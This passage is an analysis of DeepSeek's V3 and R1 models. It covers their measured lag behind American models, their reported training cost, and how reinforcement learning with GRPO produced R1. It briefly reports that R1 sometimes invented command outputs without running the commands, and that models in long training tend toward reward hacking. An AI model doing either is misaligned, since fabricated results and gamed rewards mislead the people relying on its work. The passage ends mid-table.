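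It then connected R1 to a program that let it act as an agent. At each step, R1 wrote a plan and proposed six commands, three that followed the plan and three that ignored it. R1 scored each command twice, and the program ran the command with the best average score. Each attempt could last up to ten hours and use up to eight million tokens. Almost every model made at least five attempts at each task.

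METR fitted a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the time a task takes a person. Its headline figure is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%, which was slightly over 35 minutes for R1 and slightly under 33 minutes for V3. At an 80% chance of success, the models rank in the same order, but none has a figure above 20 minutes.

R1 did slightly better than o1-preview and much worse than the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. American models therefore passed R1's level on these tasks between 12 September and 22 October 2024, which puts R1 90 to 130 days behind. This is close to the three-month lag estimated by drawing a straight line between o1-mini and o1, even though the tests are very different. Comparing R1 with o1-preview alone gives a lag of 4.3 months, the same as counting from o1-mini on the ECI.

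METR wrote that open-weight models were on a par with the best models "from 7 months ago". That figure is hard to derive from its results, because o1-preview came out less than six months before the March report. The last six weeks of that period came after R1's release, and the time an evaluator needs to finish its work isn't part of China's lag.

R1 did worse on AI research. METR also ran it on RE-Bench, a set of problems in which a person or model starts with working machine-learning code and tries to improve it. R1 had 16 hours per problem, split into separate half-hour attempts, of which only the best counted. It performed about as well as a human expert at the 28th percentile. o1 did roughly as well with one hour.

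METR's summary puts R1 level with V3 and GPT-4o on RE-Bench, but its detailed results put R1 below both GPT-4o and the older Claude 3. R1 came out more than eight months after GPT-4o, so on this evidence it trailed in AI research by at least eight months. The evidence is weak, however, because RE-Bench contributed only six problems and METR put less work into adapting R1 to them than to the longer list of tasks.

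The way an evaluator adapts a model to its tests can greatly change the result. R1 had no built-in way to call outside tools, so METR told it to write its commands as blocks of code. R1 sometimes wrote no command, or several, or made up a command's output without running it. It also recovered badly from mistakes. METR spent less than a week adjusting the program that connected R1 to its tools, which noticeably improved R1's results on a separate set of practice tasks. METR speculated that basic training for agent work could improve them significantly. So some of R1's lag on long tasks probably came from a lack of tool support and agent training, which a developer can add faster than it can build a better underlying model.

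Other problems with the test could have made the result too high or too low. METR ran R1 on an outside company's servers, which kept DeepSeek from seeing the tasks but may have made the model slower or slightly worse. METR left out about 3% of runs because those servers timed out. It also had few human attempts per task, and the experts' times varied a lot.

Task length may also be an imperfect measure of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis of 228 tasks in a METR collection, finds that the time a task takes humans generally predicts well how hard it is for AI, but that the relationship has a kink between two and 30 minutes. V3 and R1 both score just above that range. The difference of two or three minutes between them is therefore too small to mean much, and METR found an even smaller difference with another set of tasks.

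The reasoning training that turned V3 into R1 helped much more on some tasks than on others. It doubled V3's score on AIME 2024 and raised scores on two competition programming benchmarks by 30 and 38 percentage points. The gains were smaller on SWE-bench Verified (seven points) and Aider Polyglot (three to four points), which are closer to everyday programming, and there was hardly any gain on METR's long tasks. OpenAI had seen a much larger improvement on the same kind of task when it switched to reasoning models, going from GPT-4o to o1-preview. In January 2025, DeepSeek had reproduced the gains from OpenAI's method in mathematics but not yet those on agent tasks.

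### Why one pair of models gives several lags

The lags so far differ partly because the dates do. For R1 and OpenAI's reasoning models, the main choices are:

| From | To | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| o1 for developers, 17 December 2024 | R1 | 34 days |
| o1 in ChatGPT, 5 December 2024 | R1 | 46 days |
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | R1-Lite-Preview, 20 November 2024 | 69 days |
| o1-preview and o1's first results, 12 September 2024 | R1 | 130 days |

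The 130-day lag runs from o1-preview to the full release of R1, so it is the least favourable to DeepSeek. The lag is 69 days between the two previews and 46 days between the two full releases. But a lag should compare models of equal ability, even if one is a preview and the other a full release. On METR's tasks, R1's measured ability was closer to o1-preview's than to o1's, so the 130-day figure is better for agent work. The 46-day figure is better for mathematics, where R1 equalled the full o1.

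Release dates also hide how long each company kept a finished model to itself. Let *h*(US) be the time an American company holds a model before releasing it, and *h*(CN) the time a Chinese company does. Then

*public lag = laboratory lag + h*(CN) *− h*(US).

If American companies wait longer than Chinese companies to release a model after training it, comparing release dates makes China look closer than it is. Dario Amodei avoided this problem by using training dates to estimate a lag of seven to ten months.

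o3 shows how large the effect can be. OpenAI released it 117 days after announcing it. Epoch AI gives it an ECI of 146.8, more than seven points above R1, and records both dates. A Chinese model that matched o3 would have a lag almost four months longer by the announcement than by the release. The announcement date has a weakness too, since nobody outside could check most of the results that OpenAI published in December, and a company can announce a model long before it is fit to release.

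Other American companies may have been holding models back too. Second Thoughts quotes the researcher Dan Hendrycks, who thought it safe to assume that almost every leading laboratory had an internal model at o1's level. He pointed to Google's small reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which people presumed Google had trained from a larger unreleased model. The policy analyst Dean Ball passed on a rumour that Google and Anthropic both had something as good as o3 or better. These claims are second-hand, and only the small Google model was public. Even if they were true, the formula also includes DeepSeek's holding time, *h*(CN), which was not zero because an early R1 existed before V3's release.

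The choice of benchmark changes the measured lag even more than the choice of date. R1 was 34 to 46 days behind in mathematics, 90 to 130 days behind on METR's general tasks and more than eight months behind on RE-Bench. On SimpleQA it had not matched the May version of GPT-4o. A single figure for R1's lag depends on how one weights these skills. The ECI sets the weights with a statistical model, but someone who cares mainly about AI research or mathematics has good reason to prefer a different weighting.

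*how far behind are open models* uses a simpler method than the ECI. It sets thresholds on each of 17 benchmarks, usually five percentage points apart, and records how many months after the first closed model the first open-weight model crossed each one. For several thresholds, the first closed model was o1-preview and the first open-weight model was R1, a lag of 4.3 months. By this measure the gap was smaller around R1's release than at any other time, and the result is much the same for Chinese open-weight models alone. Nearly all the data came from Epoch AI's collection of benchmark results, so the paper's agreement with the ECI is not independent confirmation. The agreement still suggests that China was unusually close behind when R1 was released, and that R1's lag is a poor guide to the typical lag.

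Both methods also measure backwards, from the best Chinese model of the day to the American model it matches. *how far behind are open models* contrasts this with the forward-looking gap, the time followers will need to match today's best model. If the best American model in January 2025 was o3, that gap was long. Epoch AI's comparison, which includes models from as late as December 2025, has no Chinese model above o3's score. By December, eight months had passed since o3's release and almost a year since OpenAI announced it.

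## V3's reported training cost and what it leaves out

V3's reported training cost doesn't affect the lags measured so far, but its implications for the value of America's larger AI budgets depend on which expenses it includes.

### The published sum

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* divides V3's training into three stages and prices every GPU-hour at $2.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
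|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Context extension | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

Context extension trained the model to handle longer inputs, first up to 32,000 tokens and then up to 128,000. Pre-training makes up 96% of the total cost, so errors in the figures for the other two stages would hardly change it.

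The dollar amounts are notional, because DeepSeek trained V3 on its own cluster and its researchers assumed that an H800 rents for $2 an hour. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) allow for hourly prices between $1.50 and $3.00, which would put the cost of the same GPU-hours between $4.2 million and $8.4 million.

DeepSeek's researchers wrote that their total excluded "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". An ablation experiment removes or changes one part of a design to find out how much that part contributes. The total also leaves out salaries and the cost of training the early R1-series model whose outputs V3 learned from. It doesn't include the additional cost of training R1 either, which DeepSeek later put at $294,000, according to ITPro's *DeepSeek’s R1 model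 training costs pour cold water*.

### Checking the GPU-hours

A run that costs so little should raise the suspicion that it took more computing than DeepSeek reported. One way to check is to work out how fast each chip must have been running:

*speed per chip = training compute / (GPU-hours × 3,600)*.

The rule of thumb used earlier gave about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pre-training. Dividing by 2.664 million GPU-hours, or 9.6 billion GPU-seconds, gives 343 trillion FLOP per second for each GPU.

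An H800 can do at most about 989 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, the usual format for training, so DeepSeek's chips ran at 35% of that peak. V3's training used 8-bit arithmetic for most multiplications, which in theory is twice as fast, and the chips ran at 17% of that higher peak. Both percentages are believable, since chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, and Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for pre-training on H800s.

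*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by DeepSeek's engineers, reports measurements from V3's training cluster, where 2,048 H800s processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days and 2.67 million GPU-hours, almost exactly the published number. The paper also puts the computation at 250 billion FLOP per token. The rule of thumb gives only 222 billion because it leaves out the work of comparing each token with earlier ones. With the higher figure, each chip performed 385 trillion FLOP per second, which matches the speed in the paper's table.

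These numbers agree with each other, but they all come from DeepSeek. Amodei accepted the $6 million figure for the sake of argument and noted that outsiders can verify a model's size but not how many tokens its developer trained it on. Epoch AI checked the size using the configuration file that DeepSeek published with the model. It calculated about 653 billion parameters for the experts alone, which fits the reported total of 671 billion.

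Epoch AI also found the token count normal for a model of this size and saw no evidence that DeepSeek had underreported the cost. It thought it was harder to explain why the run had been so expensive, since it estimated that the chips ran at only 23% of their peak 8-bit speed. That estimate assumes a slower version of the H800. Zhao and colleagues say DeepSeek uses the faster SXM version, which would lower the figure to 17% and make the expense even harder to explain.

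The true cost of this run could not plausibly be ten times what DeepSeek reported. V3 would have had to train on 148 trillion tokens, or the chips would have had to run at 3.5% of their 16-bit peak. An understatement by a factor of two is harder to rule out, since nobody outside DeepSeek can count the tokens, but $11 million would still be a low cost.

Press (2025), in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics*, estimated the training compute independently from V3's dimensions. For a model with *L* layers, internal vectors of length *d* and training passages of *n* tokens, his formulas come to

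*operations per token = L × (36d² + 6nd)*.

Press predicted that training V3 would take 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU-hours, and called the agreement with DeepSeek's numbers remarkably good. His cost estimate of $2.9 million is lower than DeepSeek's because he assumed $10,000 per chip per year, or $1.14 an hour.

The agreement is partly luck, because two of Press's choices had opposite effects on his result. He counted a multiplication and the addition after it as one operation, while the usual FLOP count treats them as two. He also set *n* at 32,000 tokens, a length that V3 reached only in context extension. With the usual count and passages of 4,096 tokens, the length Zhao and colleagues used, his formula gives 247 billion FLOP per token. DeepSeek's own figure is 250 billion, so the corrected calculation supports DeepSeek's account better than his published result does.

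### Where the saving came from

Willison compared V3 with Llama 3.1 405B, then Meta's largest openly released model. Meta used 30.84 million H100 GPU-hours to train it, 11 times V3's total, although both models trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Zhao and colleagues give the FLOP per token for both models, which can be used to estimate how much of the difference comes from compute per token.

| | Llama 3.1 405B | V3 pre-training | Advantage to V3 |
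|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per token | 2,448 billion | 250 billion | 9.8 times |
| Tokens | 15 trillion | 14.8 trillion | 1.01 times |
| FLOP per second per chip | 331 trillion | 385 trillion | 1.16 times |
| GPU-hours | 30.84 million | 2.664 million | 11.6 times |

The speed for Llama can be calculated from the other three numbers in its column. Nearly all of V3's advantage comes from doing less computation per token, and very little from getting more work out of each chip.

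The comparison with Llama makes V3 look especially efficient, however, because Llama is a dense model, which uses all of its 405 billion parameters on every token. Alibaba's dense Qwen model with 72 billion parameters needs 394 billion FLOP per token, only 1.6 times as many as V3. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) treat the elevenfold difference between Llama and V3 as a compute-equivalent gain, which is the compute a baseline model needed divided by the compute an equally good but more efficient model needed. They warn that the two models also differ in chips and other methods, and that their measure can't account for differences in training data.

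#### Mixture of experts

An ordinary language model passes every token through one large network in each layer. In 58 of its 61 layers, V3 replaces this network with 257 smaller ones, called experts. One expert processes every token. For each token, a component called the router scores the other 256, sends the token to the eight with the highest scores, and adds up their outputs, weighted by score. The remaining 248 do nothing for that token, which keeps the number of active parameters low.

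This works well only if the router spreads the tokens evenly. If it sends most of them to a few experts, the chips that hold those experts fall behind while the others wait. Earlier designs added a penalty for uneven routing to the training objective, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adds an adjustable number to each expert's score. After every training step, the program lowers this number for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones. The adjustment affects which experts the router picks, but not how much weight their outputs get.

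Sanderson and colleagues give two other comparisons of how much mixture of experts can save. An earlier DeepSeek model with 16 billion parameters matched Meta's Llama 2 7B with 40% of the computation, a 2.5-fold gain. Google's Switch Transformer trained about seven times faster than a dense model that used the same FLOP per token. Both gains are smaller than the tenfold difference from Llama 3.1 405B, which is another reason to doubt that mixture of experts alone explains why V3 performed so well for its cost.

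#### Compressed attention memory

A language model predicts each token by looking back at the earlier ones, through a mechanism called attention. To avoid repeating work, it stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every token it has already processed. V3 stores a much shorter summary and reconstructs the keys and values from it. Writing **h** for the model's internal vector for a token,

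**c** = *W*(down) **h**, **k** = *W*(up,k) **c**, **v** = *W*(up,v) **c**.

The matrix *W*(down) shortens the vector to **c**, and the two *W*(up) matrices expand **c** into the keys **k** and values **v**. Training adjusts all three matrices together with the rest of the model. V3 has to keep only **c** and a small vector that records the token's position.

V3 stores 70 kilobytes per token this way, while Llama 3.1 405B stores 516. For a 128,000-token input, V3 needs about nine gigabytes and Llama about 66.

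The method, called multi-head latent attention, appears in most explanations of V3's low cost, but it did little to reduce the 2.788 million GPU-hours. It mainly helps after training, by compressing the memory the model needs for users' conversations. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* credits it with efficient inference (running the finished model) and credits the mixture of experts with economical training. The method therefore explains the low price of V3's answers better than it explains the low training cost. It may have helped training indirectly, since DeepSeek's experiments with V2 found that it also improved the model's performance, but Epoch AI was unsure how far to trust those results.

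#### 8-bit arithmetic

Developers usually train models with 16-bit numbers. A chip can in theory multiply 8-bit numbers twice as fast and store them in half the memory, but the 8-bit format covers only a narrow range of values. A program has to scale a block of numbers to fit that range, and one very large value can force it to shrink all the others so much that they lose most of their precision.

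To limit the effect of extreme values, DeepSeek scaled the numbers in small groups, so an extreme value reduces precision only within its own group. It used groups of 128 for the values that pass through the model and blocks of 128 by 128 for the parameters. The H800 also adds up 8-bit products imprecisely, which caused errors of nearly 2% in one test. The engineers therefore moved the running total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 products. They also kept the most sensitive parts of the model, including attention and the router, in higher precision.

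DeepSeek tested the method on two smaller models, with 16 billion and about 230 billion parameters, training each on roughly a trillion tokens. The training error stayed within 0.25% of that of a 16-bit run. The $5.576 million leaves out the cost of research such as these tests. The final run never had to be restarted from an earlier version, but much of that reliability came from research DeepSeek had already paid for.

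#### Overlapping communication with computation

V3's experts don't all fit on one chip, so DeepSeek spread them over 64 chips in eight servers. In every layer, it had to send most tokens to other chips and then send the results back. Epoch AI calculated that just sending each token to its eight experts would move about 10²⁰ bytes over the run. With each chip receiving 50 gigabytes a second over the network, this would take more than 11 days. The total transfer time, including the return transfers and the second pass that training requires, could be longer than the entire 55-day run.

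DeepSeek cut the traffic by restricting each token to experts on at most four servers. A token crosses the slow network once for each server and then uses the faster links inside that server. The remaining traffic still took about as long as the computation.

A scheduling method called DualPipe hides most of this delay. Training alternates between a forward pass, in which the model makes predictions, and a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters. DualPipe pairs a piece of the forward pass with a piece of the backward pass, so a chip can compute for one while the data for the other are in transit. In Zhao and colleagues' measurements, chips were still idle for about two seconds of each 20-second training step because they had no piece of work ready.

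In theory, 8-bit arithmetic and overlapping could each have doubled the speed, but V3's chips ended up only 16% faster than Llama's. Most of the gain probably went to offsetting the extra traffic that a mixture of experts creates. Without overlapping, the run might have taken about twice as long and cost around $11 million. The mixture of experts made a tenfold saving theoretically possible, and the engineering let DeepSeek keep most of it.

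#### What was new in V3

| Method | What it mainly reduces | Public before V3? |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Computation per token | Yes, in DeepSeek's V2 and an earlier paper |
| Multi-head latent attention | Memory when the model runs | Yes, in V2 |
| 8-bit training | Time and memory per multiplication | Not in a large open-weight model, according to DeepSeek |
| DualPipe | Waiting for data | No |

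DeepSeek had published the method behind most of the saving by May 2024, seven months before V3. Its earlier model, V2, already had 236 billion parameters but used only 21 billion of them per token.

Observers disagree about how new the rest was. In *DeepSeek Debates*, an analysis by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) wrote that leading US laboratories had used 8-bit training for some time. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* reports similar doubts from people who thought high-performance computing specialists had long done such optimisation. It argues that V3 is better judged by how good it is for the FLOP used to train it, and that it does extremely well by this measure. The doubts still matter for estimating a lead. If American companies were already using these methods privately, V3 showed that DeepSeek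 had caught up in efficiency, which outsiders could easily mistake for a lead.

### One run, all research or owned hardware

Within weeks of R1's release, people were quoting costs for DeepSeek from under $6 million to well over $1 billion. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reports that Bank of America called the low figure "misleading" because it left out research and experiments. Patel and colleagues called it wrong, comparing it to quoting the price of one component as the cost of a whole product. But DeepSeek had said what it was leaving out, and the figures don't contradict each other because they count different things.

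| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $5.576 million | One training run, at an assumed rent | DeepSeek |
| "a few $10M's" | Training of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Amodei |
| More than $500 million | DeepSeek's spending on GPUs over its history | Patel and colleagues |
| About $1 billion | The chips DeepSeek reportedly held | Amodei |
| About $1.6 billion | All servers, shared with High-Flyer | Patel and colleagues |
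| $944 million | Operating those servers | Patel and colleagues |
| About $5 billion | OpenAI's computing for research and development in 2024 | Denain and Wu |

The $5.576 million reported for V3 should be compared with the cost of training Sonnet. Commentators who compared it with the billions that US companies spend in total made DeepSeek look hundreds of times more efficient than it was. Patel and colleagues made the same point when they argued that Anthropic would not have needed to raise billions if training Sonnet had been its only large expense.

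The $1.6 billion is the price of equipment that lasts for years and that DeepSeek and High-Flyer also use for trading, serving customers and other research, so treating it as the cost of V3 is just as misleading. If the servers last four years, hold about 50,000 chips and cost $944 million to operate over that time, the total of $2.54 billion works out to $1.45 per chip per hour, somewhat less than the $2 that DeepSeek assumed. These assumptions are rough, and SemiAnalysis derives its totals from its own model of the chip market, not from DeepSeek's accounts. Still, its estimate of a very large fleet is compatible with a $5.6 million training run.

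DeepSeek has not published its spending on research computing, which would be the most useful figure for judging what V3 cost to develop. Denain and Wu estimated what share of such spending goes to the final training runs of released models at three other companies. Their estimates were 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, and 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu matched each company's spending with the models it released about three months later, because a developer pays for research before the model comes out.

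If V3's final run was between 9.6% and 22.6% of the research computing behind it, that computing cost between $25 million and $58 million in total. This range is only illustrative, because the shares have wide margins of error and cover all the models a company released in a year, and DeepSeek may have worked differently from all three companies. But it suggests that counting research would multiply V3's cost by between four and ten. An estimate several hundred times higher has to include the whole server fleet.

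Amodei wrote that DeepSeek's total spending was "not vastly different" from that of US laboratories. His own estimate only partly supports this. He valued DeepSeek's chips at about $1 billion, a cost spread over several years of use, whereas OpenAI spent $5 billion on research computing in 2024 alone. DeepSeek had far more money than the $5.576 million reported for training V3, but it was probably still spending several times less than the largest American developers.

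### Whether V3 was cheaper than the trend predicted

Amodei also argued that V3's cost was not unusual. Developers continually find ways to do more with less computing, and he guessed that these gains cut the cost of a given level of performance about fourfold each year. Given when Anthropic had trained Sonnet, he expected an equally capable new model to cost a third or a quarter as much. He thought V3 was less capable than Sonnet, a gap he equated to about a factor of two in training cost, and he considered this estimate generous to DeepSeek. Multiplying the two factors, he concluded that a model like V3 could cost an eighth as much as Sonnet and still be on trend.

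One can write his argument as

*expected saving = gᵗ × q*,

where *g* is the yearly fall in cost, *t* is the time between the two training runs in years, and *q* allows for the weaker performance of the cheaper model. Amodei's *g* is 4 and his *q* is 2. For *t* he counted up to the day he wrote. With the seven to ten months that he himself put between the two training runs, the expected saving falls from eight times to between 4.5 and 6.3.

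Amodei did not give Sonnet's exact cost. If "a few $10M's" means $20 million to $50 million, Sonnet cost 3.6 to 9 times as much as V3. The table shows the predictions for different yearly rates, with his *q* held at 2.

| Yearly fall in cost | Expected saving after 7 months | After 10 months | How V3's saving of 3.6 to 9 times compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.68 times | 2.7 | 3.1 | Larger than expected |
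| 4 times | 4.5 | 6.3 | About as expected |
| 10 times | 7.7 | 13.6 | Mostly smaller than expected |

The rate of 1.68 comes from a paper that Amodei's team published in 2020, and he thought progress had probably sped up a lot since then. Patel and colleagues also gave fourfold as the usual estimate and attributed a tenfold rate to Amodei. In his essay, however, tenfold describes either a rare large innovation or the drop in the price of using a model between the original GPT-4 and Sonnet, over 15 months. Prices also depend on profit margins, so they are a poor guide to training costs.

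V3 is therefore consistent with Amodei's trend, but the test is weak. The observed saving is uncertain by a factor of 2.5, and *q* is his judgement of a competitor's model. V3 and the October version of Sonnet split the six benchmarks compared earlier. If V3 was as good as the Sonnet whose cost he had in mind, *q* is 1 and the fourfold trend predicts a saving of only 2.2 to 3.2 times. V3 would then have been cheaper than expected even if Sonnet cost $20 million.

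The choice of baseline matters even more. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, five months before V3, and a fourfold yearly decline implies a 1.8-fold saving over that period. V3 needed about ten times less computation than Llama and performed at least as well, which put it far ahead of the trend. Sonnet is the better baseline for comparing DeepSeek with the best American practice, because Meta had chosen an expensive dense design. But only Anthropic knows what Sonnet cost, whereas Llama's figures were public, so people who relied on public information had good reason to be surprised by V3.

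Epoch AI's judgement was close to Amodei's, and it guessed that DeepSeek was still about six months behind the leading US laboratories in software efficiency. If efficiency improves fourfold a year, six months corresponds to a factor of two in computing. In July 2024, Liang Wenfeng had put the best Chinese developers' disadvantage at a factor of four. Together, the estimates suggest some catching up in the second half of that year, though they come from different people using different methods.

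Later estimates do little to narrow down the rate. Patel and colleagues' fourfold figure covers improvements in methods. Press cites an estimate that the price of GPU computing halves about every two years, which means that hardware alone lowers it by a factor of about 1.4 a year. If Amodei meant his fourfold figure to include better hardware, as parts of his essay suggest, better methods account for a factor of about 2.8 a year. That lower rate would be the right one for comparing V3 with a model trained on similar chips, and it would make V3 look slightly better relative to the trend.

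A more basic problem is that the computing an innovation saves can depend on the model's scale. Sanderson and colleagues trained small language models at two sizes, adding known improvements to measure how much computing each one saved. Some improvements worked at both sizes, and together these cut the computing needed by a factor of up to 3.5. Others made the smallest models worse, a disadvantage that disappeared only as the models grew. Sanderson and colleagues count mixture of experts among the methods that need scale, with the largest gains in models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP. V3 used more than 30 times that amount. A single yearly rate assumes the same proportional savings at every scale, so a rate measured on smaller models could be well off for a model like V3.

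### What cost can say about a lag

Training cost can help to estimate how long a company with less money should need to catch up, which the measured lags do not show.

Suppose the leader spends *C* on a training run and the follower can afford *B*. If the follower can use improved methods as soon as they exist, the conversion applied earlier to Liang's fourfold disadvantage also works for budgets. With *g* again the yearly fall in cost, the follower can afford to match the leader after

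*log (C / B) / log g* years.

If Sonnet cost $30 million and costs fall fourfold a year, a company with $5.6 million to spend could match it after about 15 months. It could build a model that is worse by Amodei's factor of two after about nine months, which is within his estimate of seven to ten. This calculation reuses Amodei's numbers, so it doesn't independently confirm his estimate, but it shows that V3's low cost and its lag are consistent with each other without any exceptional breakthrough.

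The formula also contradicts what investors concluded in January 2025. With *g* at 4, each doubling of the leader's spending adds six months to its lead, and spending ten times as much as the follower gives it a 20-month lead. A large budget would still produce a lead even if every number DeepSeek published is right. Amodei expected the leaders to use their own efficiency gains to train larger models, so a fall in the cost of matching last year's model would not mean that they needed fewer chips.

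The formula takes the cost of the run as the follower's entire budget, but DeepSeek had access to many times more computing power than it used for V3. The cost may have been low because DeepSeek chose a small run, or because it had learned enough from its experiments to need only one. Its budget for a more ambitious model could have been much larger, which would make the waiting time correspondingly shorter.

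Cost also gives little evidence of how a follower became efficient. Epoch AI describes three ways for a laboratory with less computing power to make up the difference: improving its own algorithms and data faster than its richer rivals, copying their innovations, or using their models, for example to generate training data. A successful run using any of these methods could cost $5.576 million. The last two methods work only while someone else is ahead, which was Liang's objection to imitation.

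Denain and Wu's estimates of how companies split their computing between research and final training runs might help distinguish leaders from followers. A company that learns from others what works should need fewer experiments and can put more of its computing into final runs. MiniMax's final-run share of 22.6%, compared with OpenAI's 9.6%, fits this pattern, but Z.ai's 12.3% does not clearly fit, and three companies are too few to settle the question. DeepSeek has not published its own share. The best evidence that it did more than copy is its earlier work on V2, when it developed and published its attention method and its version of mixture of experts months before V3 made them famous.

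## How R1 reproduced reasoning training within months

V3 scored only about half as well as R1 on AIME 2024, and DeepSeek made up the difference with a kind of training that OpenAI had unveiled only in September 2024. V3's low cost therefore doesn't explain why R1 came out so soon after o1. If any company with a good pre-trained model could have done the same, the short lag reflects how easy it was to catch up in the winter of 2024–25. If DeepSeek worked the method out for itself, the lag is better evidence of what Chinese laboratories can do alone.

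DeepSeek's researchers described the training in a preprint in January 2025. The peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), appeared in Nature that September with more detail. The researchers trained R1-Zero as an experiment in pure reinforcement learning and R1 as the product.

### R1-Zero: learning from checked answers

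DeepSeek built R1-Zero from V3-Base, the version of V3 that had been pre-trained but not yet trained to answer questions. DeepSeek skipped supervised fine-tuning, the usual next step, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Its researchers suspected that human examples would hold the model back, because people often leave the checking and false starts out of their written solutions.

DeepSeek gave the model a short instruction to write its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another, with no advice on how to reason. A program then scored each attempt. For math problems, it compared the final answer with the correct one and gave 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For programming problems, it ran the code against a set of tests. The model also received an equally weighted reward for following the format.

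The questions covered mathematics (26,000), programming (17,000, plus 8,000 bug-fixing tasks), science (22,000) and logic (15,000), according to the researchers' supplement. They left out mathematical proofs because these are hard to check automatically. They also avoided using a second neural network to judge the reasoning, because a model in long training tends to find answers that score well without solving the problem, a failure known as reward hacking.

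### Group Relative Policy Optimization

A score of 1 or 0 means little by itself. A correct answer to an easy question is nothing special, while a correct answer to a question that the model nearly always gets wrong is worth learning from. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that Zhihong Shao, one of R1's developers, and colleagues described in 2024, handles this by comparing the model's answers with each other. The model answers the same question several times, and each answer *i* with reward *r* gets an advantage

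*Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards*.

Suppose the model gives four answers and only one is correct. Leaving the format reward aside, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong answer gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Training makes the correct answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these numbers. If a share *p* of the group is correct, the advantage of a correct answer is √((1 − *p*) / *p*), so rarer successes count for more. DeepSeek used groups of 16, where a single correct answer gets +3.87. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question.

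The full objective limits how far the model can move at once. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the model wrote 8,192 answers at a time and then went through 16 updates based on them, so by the last update it was no longer quite the model that had written the answers. GRPO corrects for this with the ratio *ρᵢ*, the probability that the current model gives answer *i* divided by the probability that the earlier one did. Training maximises the average over the group of

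*min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ) − βD*.

The clip function holds the ratio between 1 − *ε* and 1 + *ε*, so making a good answer more likely brings no further gain once the ratio reaches 1 + *ε*. *D* measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy of itself, and *β* sets the penalty for this. DeepSeek kept both restraints loose. It set *β* at 0.001 and replaced the reference copy every 400 updates. In the first reinforcement learning stage for R1, it set *ε* at 10, which let an answer become 11 times as likely before the limit applied.

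The standard alternative to GRPO, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), takes a lot of memory and computing because it trains a second network, usually about as large as the model, to predict the final reward from a partly written answer. That prediction is also difficult for a reasoning model, which may later reject what it has already written. In a test on a model with 16 billion parameters, PPO did much worse than GRPO at a common default setting but came close to it after tuning. GRPO therefore saved DeepSeek money and effort, but reasoning training was probably possible without it.

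### What the training achieved

Over 10,400 updates, R1-Zero's average score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The score jumped after update 8,200, when the researchers doubled the maximum answer length to about 65,000 tokens. It reached 86.7% when they took the most common of 16 answers to each problem. The January 2025 version of *DeepSeek-R1* reported an average of 71.0%, so both averages are in use. The lower one may come from an earlier point in training.

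The model's answers grew steadily longer, though it wasn't rewarded for length, because longer working led to more correct results. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. In one much-quoted passage, the model interrupts its algebra to announce an "aha moment" and starts again. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed the paper for Nature, told Science News that it was premature to draw conclusions about what goes on inside the models (*A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*). Test scores rose however one interprets such passages.

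The method depended on the starting model. DeepSeek first tried it on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and neither improved meaningfully on AIME. Both models began to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. Models with 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion parameters all improved a great deal.

One reason may be that V3-Base already solved enough problems for GRPO to work well. If a model solves a problem with probability *p*, the chance that a group of 16 answers contains at least one correct one is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁶. At 15.6%, V3-Base's starting score on AIME, that chance is 93%. At 1% it is 15%, and the model learns nothing from most groups about how to solve the problem. These figures are rough guides, since real problems vary in difficulty. DeepSeek's researchers similarly wrote that V3-Base had seen enough mathematics and code in pre-training to produce plausible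 solutions, which reinforcement learning could then pick out. R1's quick success in reasoning was thus partly a result of the money and engineering that had gone into V3.

### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was unpleasant to use. It mixed English and Chinese in the same answer, its reasoning was hard to read, and it was weak at writing and general questions. DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and trained R1 in four stages:

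1. It fine-tuned the model on a few thousand worked examples. R1-Zero had produced the reasoning, a program had kept the correct and readable cases, and V3 and human annotators had rewritten them in a conversational style.
2. It ran reinforcement learning as for R1-Zero, with an added reward for the share of words in the right language.
3. It had the resulting model answer a large set of questions, kept about 600,000 correct answers, added 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other general tasks, and fine-tuned on all of them.
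4. It ran reinforcement learning again on a mixture of checkable questions and general requests, with neural networks trained to judge helpfulness and safety.

Guo and colleagues tested the model after each stage:

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | R1 (stage 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
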